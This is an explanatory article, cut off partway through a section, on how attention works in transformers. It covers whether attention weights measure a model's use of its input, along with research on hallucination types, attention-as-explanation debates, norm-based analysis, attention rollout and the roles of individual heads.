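# Attention in transformers and whether better focus on the input reduces hallucination and incoherence

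## How attention works and what counts as a hallucination

Attention is the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier words while it works out the next one. Almost every current chatbot runs on the transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. For each earlier piece of text, a transformer computes a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the piece contributes to the current step. Transformers also misreport documents that users have pasted in and get facts about the world wrong in fluent prose. Researchers call both kinds of error *hallucination*. Attention is the only route by which information passes from one piece of text to another inside the network, so a model that focused better on its input might hallucinate less and become incoherent less often. How far that is true depends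 on what the weights do and on the type of error.

### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), an MIT doctoral thesis on reducing hallucinations, describes the basic training objective as maximising the summed log probability of each token given the tokens before it, over a large body of text. This objective does not directly reward truth or fidelity to a document, so at this stage a model learns them only as far as they help it predict the training text. Later rounds of training can add other objectives.

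Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token (512 numbers in the original transformer). The original design adds a second list that encodes position, because attention alone ignores word order. The resulting vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

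Each layer writes twice. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use throughout their survey, the two steps are:

x_mid = x + Attn(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and FFN is the output of its feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each step, but this doesn't affect anything below.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and those scores become the next-token probabilities.

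### One attention head by hand

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every token's vector by three of these matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the keys of the tokens up to that point decide the weights. The values are what the head then mixes. In symbols:

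Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The ᵀ means that K's rows become columns, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. d is the number of entries in each query or key, which was 64 in the original model. Softmax takes a row of scores, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of these results.

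In a hypothetical example, a single attention head processes the text "Ana lives in Lima", with each word treated as one token. At "Lima", where the model predicts the next token, the head's query has dot products of 2, 0, 0 and 6 with the four keys. If d is 4, dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 3. The value vectors below are invented and have only two numbers each, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

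| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (2, 0) | (0.22, 0) |
| lives | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (1, 1) | (0.04, 0.04) |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.04) |
| Lima | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.62) |
| Total | | 24.80 | 1.00 | | (0.26, 1.70) |

The head's result is (0.26, 1.70), which is mostly the value of "Lima" with a little of the value of "Ana". A fourth learned matrix, the output projection, maps this short vector back to the full width of the residual stream. The layer then adds the result to the running vector at "Lima" rather than replacing that vector.

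The division by √d directly affects how sharp the weights are. Without it, the scores in the example would be 2, 0, 0 and 6, and "Lima" would take about 98% of the weight. The problem grows with d. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d at 64, scores would typically differ by something like 8, which makes one weight roughly 3,000 times the other. They suspected that with such large differences, softmax leaves training with almost no gradient, the signal a network learns from, so they divided by √d to bring the spread back to about 1. A recent tutorial, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), states this explanation as fact.

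The formula leaves out the causal mask. During training, a transformer processes all positions in a sentence at once, so without a mask it could read the next word, "in", at the position of "lives" instead of learning to predict it. The mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the minus infinity is 0, those tokens get no weight, and at "lives" this head can divide its weight only between "Ana" and "lives". The mask also applies when the model generates text, so if a user pastes a document and types a question after it, the model computes its vectors for the document without access to the question.

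Every unmasked token gets a weight above zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. "Lives" and "in" get 4% each despite their unremarkable scores, and even a score of −10 would produce a small positive weight, although computer arithmetic may round a tiny weight down to zero. Softmax also divides by the total, so the weights always sum to one. A head therefore cannot raise its weight on one token without lowering the weight on others, and it must attend to something at every step, even when nothing in the text is useful to it.

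### Where a head looks and what it copies

The weights came entirely from queries and keys, so replacing every value vector in the table would leave the column of weights unchanged. This separation is central to Elhage and colleagues' account of attention heads. They describe a query-key circuit, which determines which tokens a head moves information from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what the head reads there and how it writes the result. Each circuit has its own pair of matrices. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes the first circuit as determining where the model should look, and the second as retrieving information from that place and writing it at the current token.

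Two heads with identical attention weights can do different things. One that puts 0.81 on "Lima" might copy the word's identity, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. Another might copy only the fact that the word names a city or ends a clause. A head that puts high weight on a token may even be removing information about it. Elhage and colleagues found some heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose output-value matrices have large negative eigenvalues, which roughly means that the head writes back the negative of what it reads. They tentatively suggest that these heads clear out information the model no longer needs.

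A word's contribution also depends on the size of its value vector. If the value vector of "Ana" were (20, 0) instead of (2, 0), with the weights still at 0.11 for "Ana" and 0.81 for "Lima", "Ana" would contribute 2.2 to the mixture and "Lima" 1.62. Ferrando and colleagues warn that analyzing attention weights alone overlooks the magnitude of the vectors being weighted. This is one reason why "focus on the input" needs a more careful definition than a high attention weight.

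### Why there are many heads and many layers

A single head returns one average. If the model needs both who lives somewhere and where, a head that splits its weight evenly between "Ana" and "Lima" returns a blend of the two values, and later layers may struggle to recover either one. Vaswani and colleagues give this averaging as their reason for using several heads side by side. Their model has eight, each working on vectors of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so the total computation stays close to that of one large head. They describe the layer as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products into the residual stream. The second description is more useful for studying heads individually because it shows each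 head's separate contribution to the sum.

Adding layers lets heads use the results of earlier heads, which adding heads to a single layer does not. A head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has already changed, so its queries and keys can depend on what first-layer heads found. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with attention and no feed-forward layers. With one layer, such a model can only learn rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In two-layer models, they found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. To do this, they need each token's vector to include information about the previous token, which a first-layer head must add. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers by comparison. By the upper ones, the vector at "Lima" represents both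 the word and whatever earlier heads have brought in from elsewhere in the text.

### Where the model keeps what it learned in training

Attention moves information between tokens, but a model can also answer "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" without being given a document. It then uses knowledge stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Papers often call this parametric knowledge. Most of the evidence suggests that it is stored mainly in the feed-forward layers.

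Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each layer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva and colleagues interpret this as a memory in which each row of the first matrix is a pattern to match, and the corresponding row of the second is what the layer adds to the stream when the pattern matches. To test this interpretation, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 patterns, and collected the 25 training snippets that activated each pattern most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable theme for every pattern, such as phrases that end in a time range or passages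 about television shows. In the lower layers the snippets often shared little more than a last word, while in the upper layers they shared a topic.

The study most directly shows pattern detection in one fairly small model, and finding a detector for television shows is weaker evidence than finding a stored fact. Later work partly closed this gap by locating particular facts in feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and editing them there. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews this line of work and counts it as strong evidence that models keep facts in these layers.

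Another kind of evidence comes from ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) ablated feed-forward layers and attention over sliding spans of layers, and compared the effect on factual words with the effect on function words such as "the". Ablating feed-forward layers separated the two kinds of words most clearly. Ablating attention separated them less, though not negligibly, and ablating both together separated them no more than ablating feed-forward layers alone. The last result illustrates that components overlap, so the effects of separate ablations cannot be added up as if they were independent.

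The division of labour may also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) disrupted the subject of a factual sentence, restored one component at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability recovered. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT-2 and a Llama model, while early attention layers mattered most in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Another test initially conflicted with the attention finding, because corrupting those same attention layers barely reduced the effect. The researchers attributed this to a weakness in that method and tried a blunter ablation, setting the output of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject, which again supported the attention finding. The four models in their main results have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is still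 a fair first approximation that attention retrieves information and feed-forward layers store it, with at least one apparent exception among widely used models.

An attention head can copy information from a document, and a feed-forward layer can supply information learned in training. The model adds both to the residual stream, and the next-token scores depend on the total.

### Three kinds of error

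The word "hallucination" came into the field through machine translation, where it meant fluent output unrelated to the source sentence. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) surveys later definitions and concludes that the field still has no quantitative one, meaning a measurable criterion for deciding whether an output is a hallucination. For a question about attention, the most useful way to sort errors is by what one has to consult to spot them.

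A *contextual hallucination* is output that contradicts the context supplied with the request (a document, passage or image) or is not supported by it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that claims the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019. A reader can spot this mistake using only the article.

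A *factual hallucination* is output that is false about the world, whatever the supplied context says. Brunello's example is an answer that names Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Detecting a factual hallucination requires a source outside the conversation. Chuang similarly distinguishes contextual from "parametric" hallucinations, but defines the parametric kind by its cause, which is knowledge that is missing from the parameters or only weakly encoded there. The two definitions usually cover the same answers, but they differ when a model repeats a false statement from a document it was given. That output is factually wrong, but it wasn't caused by a gap in the parameters.

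*Incoherence* is output that loops, contradicts itself, drifts off topic or stops being language. A reader can detect it from the output alone. In a crude case, a model repeats one phrase until it reaches its length limit. In another of Brunello's examples, Nick has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the rest and buys 2 more. The model correctly works out that 3 apples remain after the meal, then writes that Nick "has 6 apples", adds 2 and answers 8 instead of 5. Brunello classes this as a hallucination, specifically a logical inconsistency. It makes sense to treat it as incoherence here, because the model contradicted a figure it had just written, and better focus on the user's document would not obviously have helped.

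The hard cases are statements that get different results when checked against the document and against real-world facts. Suppose the summary of the Ebola article adds that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. The taxonomy lists this as a hallucination because the article doesn't mention it. But the statement is true, so by the definitions above it is a contextual hallucination and not a factual one. Whether it is a fault depends on what the reader wanted. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source tool for checking generated text claim by claim, notes that such additions may be useful when they are accurate. Someone who asked for background might welcome the sentence, but a lawyer summarising a contract would not want information that isn't in the contract.

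*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a sharper example. The context states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998. This answer is correct, but it is a contextual hallucination because it contradicts the context. Had the model stuck to its input, it would have answered 2001, which is a factual hallucination. In a case like this, better focus on the input makes the output more accurate only if the document is right.

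Published labels do not always match these distinctions. Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic generally means that the output contradicts the input. In Brunello's survey, extrinsic means that the input can neither confirm nor refute the output, whereas in *The Map of Misbelief* it means that the output has no grounding in the training data. The COVID-19 sentence is extrinsic in the first sense but may well not be in the second. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, criticizes earlier schemes for conflating hallucination with factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) agrees with those who would separate the two entirely, judging factuality against an outside authority and hallucination by whether the response fits the evidence the model was supposed to use. On that view, "factual hallucination" is close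 to a misnomer. The phrase is still useful for false statements about the world, as long as readers remember that a reduction in one paper's "hallucination rate" may not be evidence of a reduction in another's.

Studies that try to detect hallucinations, whether from attention weights or other signals, mostly report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated example higher than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector scores three hallucinated answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones at 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so when they are rare, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

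## What focus on the input means and whether attention weights measure it

"Focus on the input" can mean at least four things, and a model can have one kind of focus without the others. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and pastes in a report that says "The bridge opened in 1932. Repairs in 2011 cost 4 million dollars." The model has so far written "The bridge opened in", and the next token should be "1932".

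*Concentration* is how few tokens receive most of a head's weight. A common measure is entropy, the sum of −w log w over all the weights w, where a low value means high concentration. With logarithms to base 2, four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.24 bits, whichever token gets the 0.97.

*Context share* is the part of a head's attention weight that falls on the supplied context (here the report) rather than on the model's own output. *Relevance share* is the part that falls on the tokens containing the answer, here "1932". To measure it, someone has to mark those tokens in advance, which is easy for a date and hard for a summary. *Influence* is how much the output changes when someone alters an input token or removes its contribution.

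The table shows three hypothetical heads when the model has to produce the year. For simplicity, none of them gives any weight to the question.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "1932" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Weight on "2011" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the rest of the report | 0.05 | 0.84, thinly spread | 0.15 |
| Weight on the model's own output | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
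| Concentration | high | low | medium |
| Context share | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Relevance share | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Head A is the most concentrated and has the highest context share, but it attends to the year of the repairs. Head B puts nine tenths of its weight on the report and almost none on the answer. Head C has by far the highest relevance share and the lowest context share.

The table omits influence because attention weights don't measure it. One way to measure it is to change "1932" to "1947" in the report and run the model again. If the model now answers 1947, the token influenced the answer. If the bridge is famous and the model still answers 1932 from stored knowledge, the token had little influence, however much weight it received. Influence isn't always desirable, since "2011" could strongly influence a wrong answer.

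The result also depends on what the experimenter changes. Altering a token in the text affects every head and layer that draws on it. Setting its attention weight to zero in one head removes only that head's direct use of the token, and other heads may still carry the same information. A test on one head can therefore show almost no influence from a token that the answer depends on.

### The argument in six premises

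The case for better focus as a remedy for hallucination and incoherence rests on six premises:

1. Attention weights measure how much a model uses each part of its input.
2. Some heads carry information from the input into the output, and accuracy depends on them.
3. These heads sometimes give relevant tokens too little weight.
4. Hallucinations coincide with those lapses.
5. Correcting the weights lowers the number of errors without doing other harm.
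6. A large part of the errors that matter are of this kind.

The argument needs some of these premises more than others. Even if attention weights turn out to be a poor measure of use, raising the weight on a document might still help, because the weight partly determines what a head copies. But it would be harder to show that a model neglected a passage, or that it tends to do so when it hallucinates, because the easiest way to show either is to read the weights, and that evidence depends on premise 1. Without premise 6, the practical gain could be small even if the other five were true, because most errors might have other causes.

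### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about premise 1 before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined the practice of highlighting a text's high-weight words and presenting them as the reason for a model's decision. They mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Their networks read each text in both directions, so each word's vector also reflected its neighbours. A single attention layer averaged those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles.

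Their first test compared attention weights with two measures of influence. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. A τ of 0.4 means that the two measures agree on about seven pairs in ten. For the recurrent models, average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 depending on the dataset and class, and between attention and leave-one-out from −0.01 to 0.47. The gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

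Jain and Wallace also ran the comparison on a simpler model in which each word's vector depended on that word alone. Attention weights were a much better guide in this model, where their average τ with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

The other experiments changed only the weights. In one, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text and often found little change in the output, even where one word had held most of the weight. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and frequently found sets with almost no overlap with the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", yet the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive under both. In the diabetes notes, however,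 shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot when the model detected the disease, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. The model had not produced those weights and might never do so. The search for them also started over for each text, and the average film review has 179 tokens whose vectors the classifier reduces to one number. They argued that, with so much freedom, finding another set of weights that gave the same number was unsurprising.

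They then tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with the same weight on every word. On two news-sorting tasks, the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the attention weights on such tasks can't reveal much. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did matter there.

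For a fairer version of the search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, although the weights did not differ as much as those from the text-by-text search. Finally, they handed various sets of weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights reflect how informative the words are, they should help this classifier too. Its F1 scores were:

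| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four, so the two sets were not interchangeable, even though the two recurrent models made nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what kind of explanation one wants. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a reader, while a *faithful* one describes what actually produced the output. Premise 1 requires a faithful explanation. On that point the reply is more of a partial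 concession than a rebuttal, because its experiment produced a coherent model that made nearly the same predictions with different attention.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored the original words and asked only whether the weights ranked the vectors entering the last attention layer by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. When they removed a single vector, the one with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In roughly 8% to 12%, removing the top vector changed it but removing the random one did not.

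Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose vectors mixed in information from surrounding words, ranking by gradient changed the decision sooner than ranking by attention weight in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They suspected that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few telling words across many vectors, so that removing any one of them hardly matters. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which fits the other two studies fairly well.

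### What carries over to transformers

None of these experiments tested a transformer that generates text. Serrano and Smith said that multi-head self-attention might behave differently, and Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions in a similar way. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical treatment, points out that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work that found the answer depends heavily on the task.

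Attention should matter more in a language model because a transformer has no other way to pass information between tokens, whereas a recurrent network has already passed information between words before attention begins. Forcing equal weights on every head should therefore do much more damage than it did to the news classifiers. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two labels, so different weights are less likely to give the same result. There is a hint of this in the 2019 data. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that randomly shuffling the weights tended to change the output on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles. That task is also the closest to copying a fact out of a supplied document.

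A model can be accurate without putting its attention weight in the right place. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studied tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the label, so a model should attend to that segment. Ordinary training sometimes produced accurate models whose attention didn't reveal the segment. Training methods that encourage sparse attention, with most weights at or near zero, helped. So higher concentration can bring a higher relevance share, at least when a model learns to concentrate its attention during training on a task with one decisive segment.

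Two of the causes of the 2019 results also exist in transformers. Each attention weight multiplies a vector, but the weight does not reflect the vector's size. The vectors also mix information from many tokens, and the mixing should be worse in models with dozens of layers.

### The size of what a head copies

As with "Ana" and "Lima" earlier, a token with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if its value vector is big enough. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a token whose value vector has size 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a token whose value vector has size 5, the first token contributes 0.09 and the second contributes 0.5. A picture of the weights would highlight the first token, even though it contributes less.

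Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method called norm-based analysis. They write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, xⱼ is that token's vector, and f applies the value matrix and then the output projection. Instead of αᵢⱼ alone, they measure the length of the whole term αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

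They applied it to BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads text without generating it, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Norm-based analysis explains why. The separator's transformed vector tends to be short when its weight is high (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of the two stays small. The correlation is weaker for commas and full stops, and almost absent for other tokens (−0.06). Generative models have similar tokens, known as attention sinks, which receive much weight although they carry little information.

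More frequent words also tended to have shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity. The attention weight had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore discounts words like "the" through the length of their vectors, and someone looking only at the weights would miss this.

In a typical BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was about 22% of their average, so correcting for length makes a modest difference for ordinary words. In the most uneven head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, enough to reverse many rankings. The worked case above is extreme for two ordinary words but much more realistic for a separator next to a content word.

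Kobayashi and colleagues also checked their measure against human judgement. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to which English one. The alignment error rate in the best layer was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms, compared with 21.0 for an established word-alignment program on the same data. Both attention figures come from pairing each German word with the English word the model had just received as input. When the researchers instead used the English word the model was about to output, the lowest error rates were 47.7 with weights and 41.4 with norms. A relevance share thus depends on the layer and on the step at which the researcher assumes the model uses the input word.

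Norms still don't measure influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use a head's output. The calculation also covers only one attention layer and excludes the feed-forward layer that follows it.

### Mixing across layers

The remaining problem is that a weight in an upper layer is hard to tie to a single input token, because by then each token's vector also contains information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. A head that attends to "1932" takes in part of this mixture, and a head that attends to "opened" may pick up the year from that word's vector.

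Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how much this matters in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time. To estimate each word's influence, they replaced it with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the words by influence and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention weight at the position the classifier reads. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

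Their remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input. To allow for the residual stream, rollout treats the new vector at each layer as half old vector and half attention output:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own vector. The product of the A matrices of successive layers estimates how much of each input token has reached each position.

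In a two-layer example with the tokens "key" and "cabinets", "key" attends only to itself in the first layer, while "cabinets" puts 0.7 on "key" and 0.3 on itself. After the correction for the old vector, the vector at "cabinets" is 0.35 "key" and 0.65 "cabinets". In the second layer, "cabinets" puts 0.2 on "key" and 0.8 on itself, which the correction turns into 0.1 and 0.9. The share that comes from "key" is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.42. The raw weight on "key" in the second layer was only 0.2, because most of what came from "key" had arrived in the first layer.

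In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation with influence from 0.29 to 0.71. A related method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow through them from each input token. Its last-layer correlation was 0.70, a level it had already reached by the third layer, but it takes far longer to compute on long texts.

The gain nearly vanished in a pretrained model, a compressed version of BERT called DistilBERT that was trained further to judge the sentiment of film reviews. When Abnar and Zuidema compared each method with gradients, the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They also warn that the causal mask in text-generating models makes rollout and flow overstate the importance of early tokens, unless one corrects for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

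*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the rollout experiments compared scores only with other quantities from the same network, not with an independent record of which words are relevant. This objection is fair for relevance share. It is weaker for premise 1, which concerns what the model itself used, because the right comparison there is how the model responds to a missing word. The paper's alternative adds gradients and a separate relevance score for each head, so it also doesn't rely on attention weights alone.

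Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict numbers. The paper uses terms such as "influence" and "information flow" to describe the results of the rollout calculation, not how the vectors inside the model actually change. This caution seems right, because rollout ignores the size of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward layers do.

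### Weights and outcomes in a recent language model

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention weights when a model was told not to use a particular word, a case close to the one in this argument. Sometimes the model obeyed, and sometimes it produced the forbidden word anyway. If failures came from overlooking the instruction, the weights at the moment of decision should have differed between the two outcomes.

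The attention weights were almost identical in failures and successes. In the cases with a strong pull towards the forbidden word, where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 in both. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The model gave more weight to the forbidden word than to the negation, but this doesn't explain the failures, because it did so just as much when it followed the instruction.

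The experiment compared attention weights with outcomes but did not remove what the heads copied. Its figures are also averages over heads and layers, which could hide a large change in a few important heads. According to the paper, attention weights are a routing signal and do not directly indicate what information the model uses. The experiment does at least show that average attention to an instruction can be a poor guide to whether the model will follow it.

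### How much of the first premise survives

Premise 1 is false in general, but a weaker version holds. If a head copies a substantial vector from a token's position, and the vector at that position still mainly represents that token, then the weight on the token is evidence that the model uses it. Researchers can check the first condition by measuring the norm of the copied vector and the second by altering the token. Without these checks, a low average weight on a document is weak evidence that the model neglected it.

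Some uses of attention weights don't need this premise. A detector that flags hallucinations from attention patterns works as long as the patterns differ between good and bad answers, whatever the reason. The claim that a model made a mistake *because* it gave the document too little attention requires much stronger evidence. The most direct support is an experiment that changes the attention and finds that the answer changes too.

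## What individual attention heads track

Premise 2 is that some heads carry information from the input into the output, and that accuracy depends on them. Testing it requires knowing what a single head does, and researchers try to find that out in four main ways.

### How researchers identify a head's role

The simplest way to find out what a head tracks is to run the model on many texts and record where the head's attention weight goes. If a head nearly always attends from an object to its verb, it tracks that relation, at least in those texts. The method needs a baseline because objects often come two words after their verbs, so a head that always attends two words back would seem to track grammar even though it only tracks position. Attention weights also can't show what the head copies or whether later layers use it.

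Ablation tests whether the model needs the head by replacing its output, and the result depends heavily on the replacement. Using zero can disrupt unrelated processing, because later layers may rely on the head's usual output. *Mean ablation* instead uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts. For a head that outputs names, this removes the particular name but keeps the information that some name belongs there. Both methods can make the head seem unnecessary if another head takes over its function.

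In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, and insert a head's output from one run into the other. If the prediction changes, the head was carrying the difference. *Path patching*, a refinement, sends the inserted output only along chosen routes, for example straight to the final scores. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through later heads. The result applies only to the difference the researchers chose to vary.

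A head's matrices stay fixed after training, so researchers can also analyse them without any text. They can pass each vocabulary token's vector through the output-value circuit and calculate which next-token scores would rise or fall if the head attended only to that token. This covers far more tokens than any set of test sentences, but it assumes that each vector represents a single token. In upper layers, the vectors mix information from several tokens.

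### Position and grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) mainly recorded attention weights. Of BERT's 144 heads, four put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. To look for grammar, the researchers treated each head as a crude parser, which predicted that a word was grammatically linked to whichever other word had the most weight. They scored these predictions on annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and compared the scores with those of the best rule of the form "always choose the word n places away".

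| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("oil price") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Distance alone can explain the results for noun pairs, but it is hard to explain those for determiners and objects that way. Each figure is also for the best of 144 heads, so small margins mean little. No single head was good at grammar in general. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all heads together, plus information about the words themselves, it linked 77% of words correctly. A classifier with word and distance information but no attention weights got 58% right. BERT's attention therefore captures a lot of grammar,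 spread over many specialized heads.

One head also did fairly well at linking expressions that refer to the same thing. It identified a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that matches words and 69% for a more elaborate rule-based system.

Clark and colleagues studied what BERT had learned and said explicitly that they weren't trying to explain its predictions. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model needs such heads. They trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, and mostly studied the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence. Some heads attended to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, others followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, that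 head picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

The researchers then removed heads by giving each one a gate, a number that multiplies its output. They continued training with a penalty on open gates:

total loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

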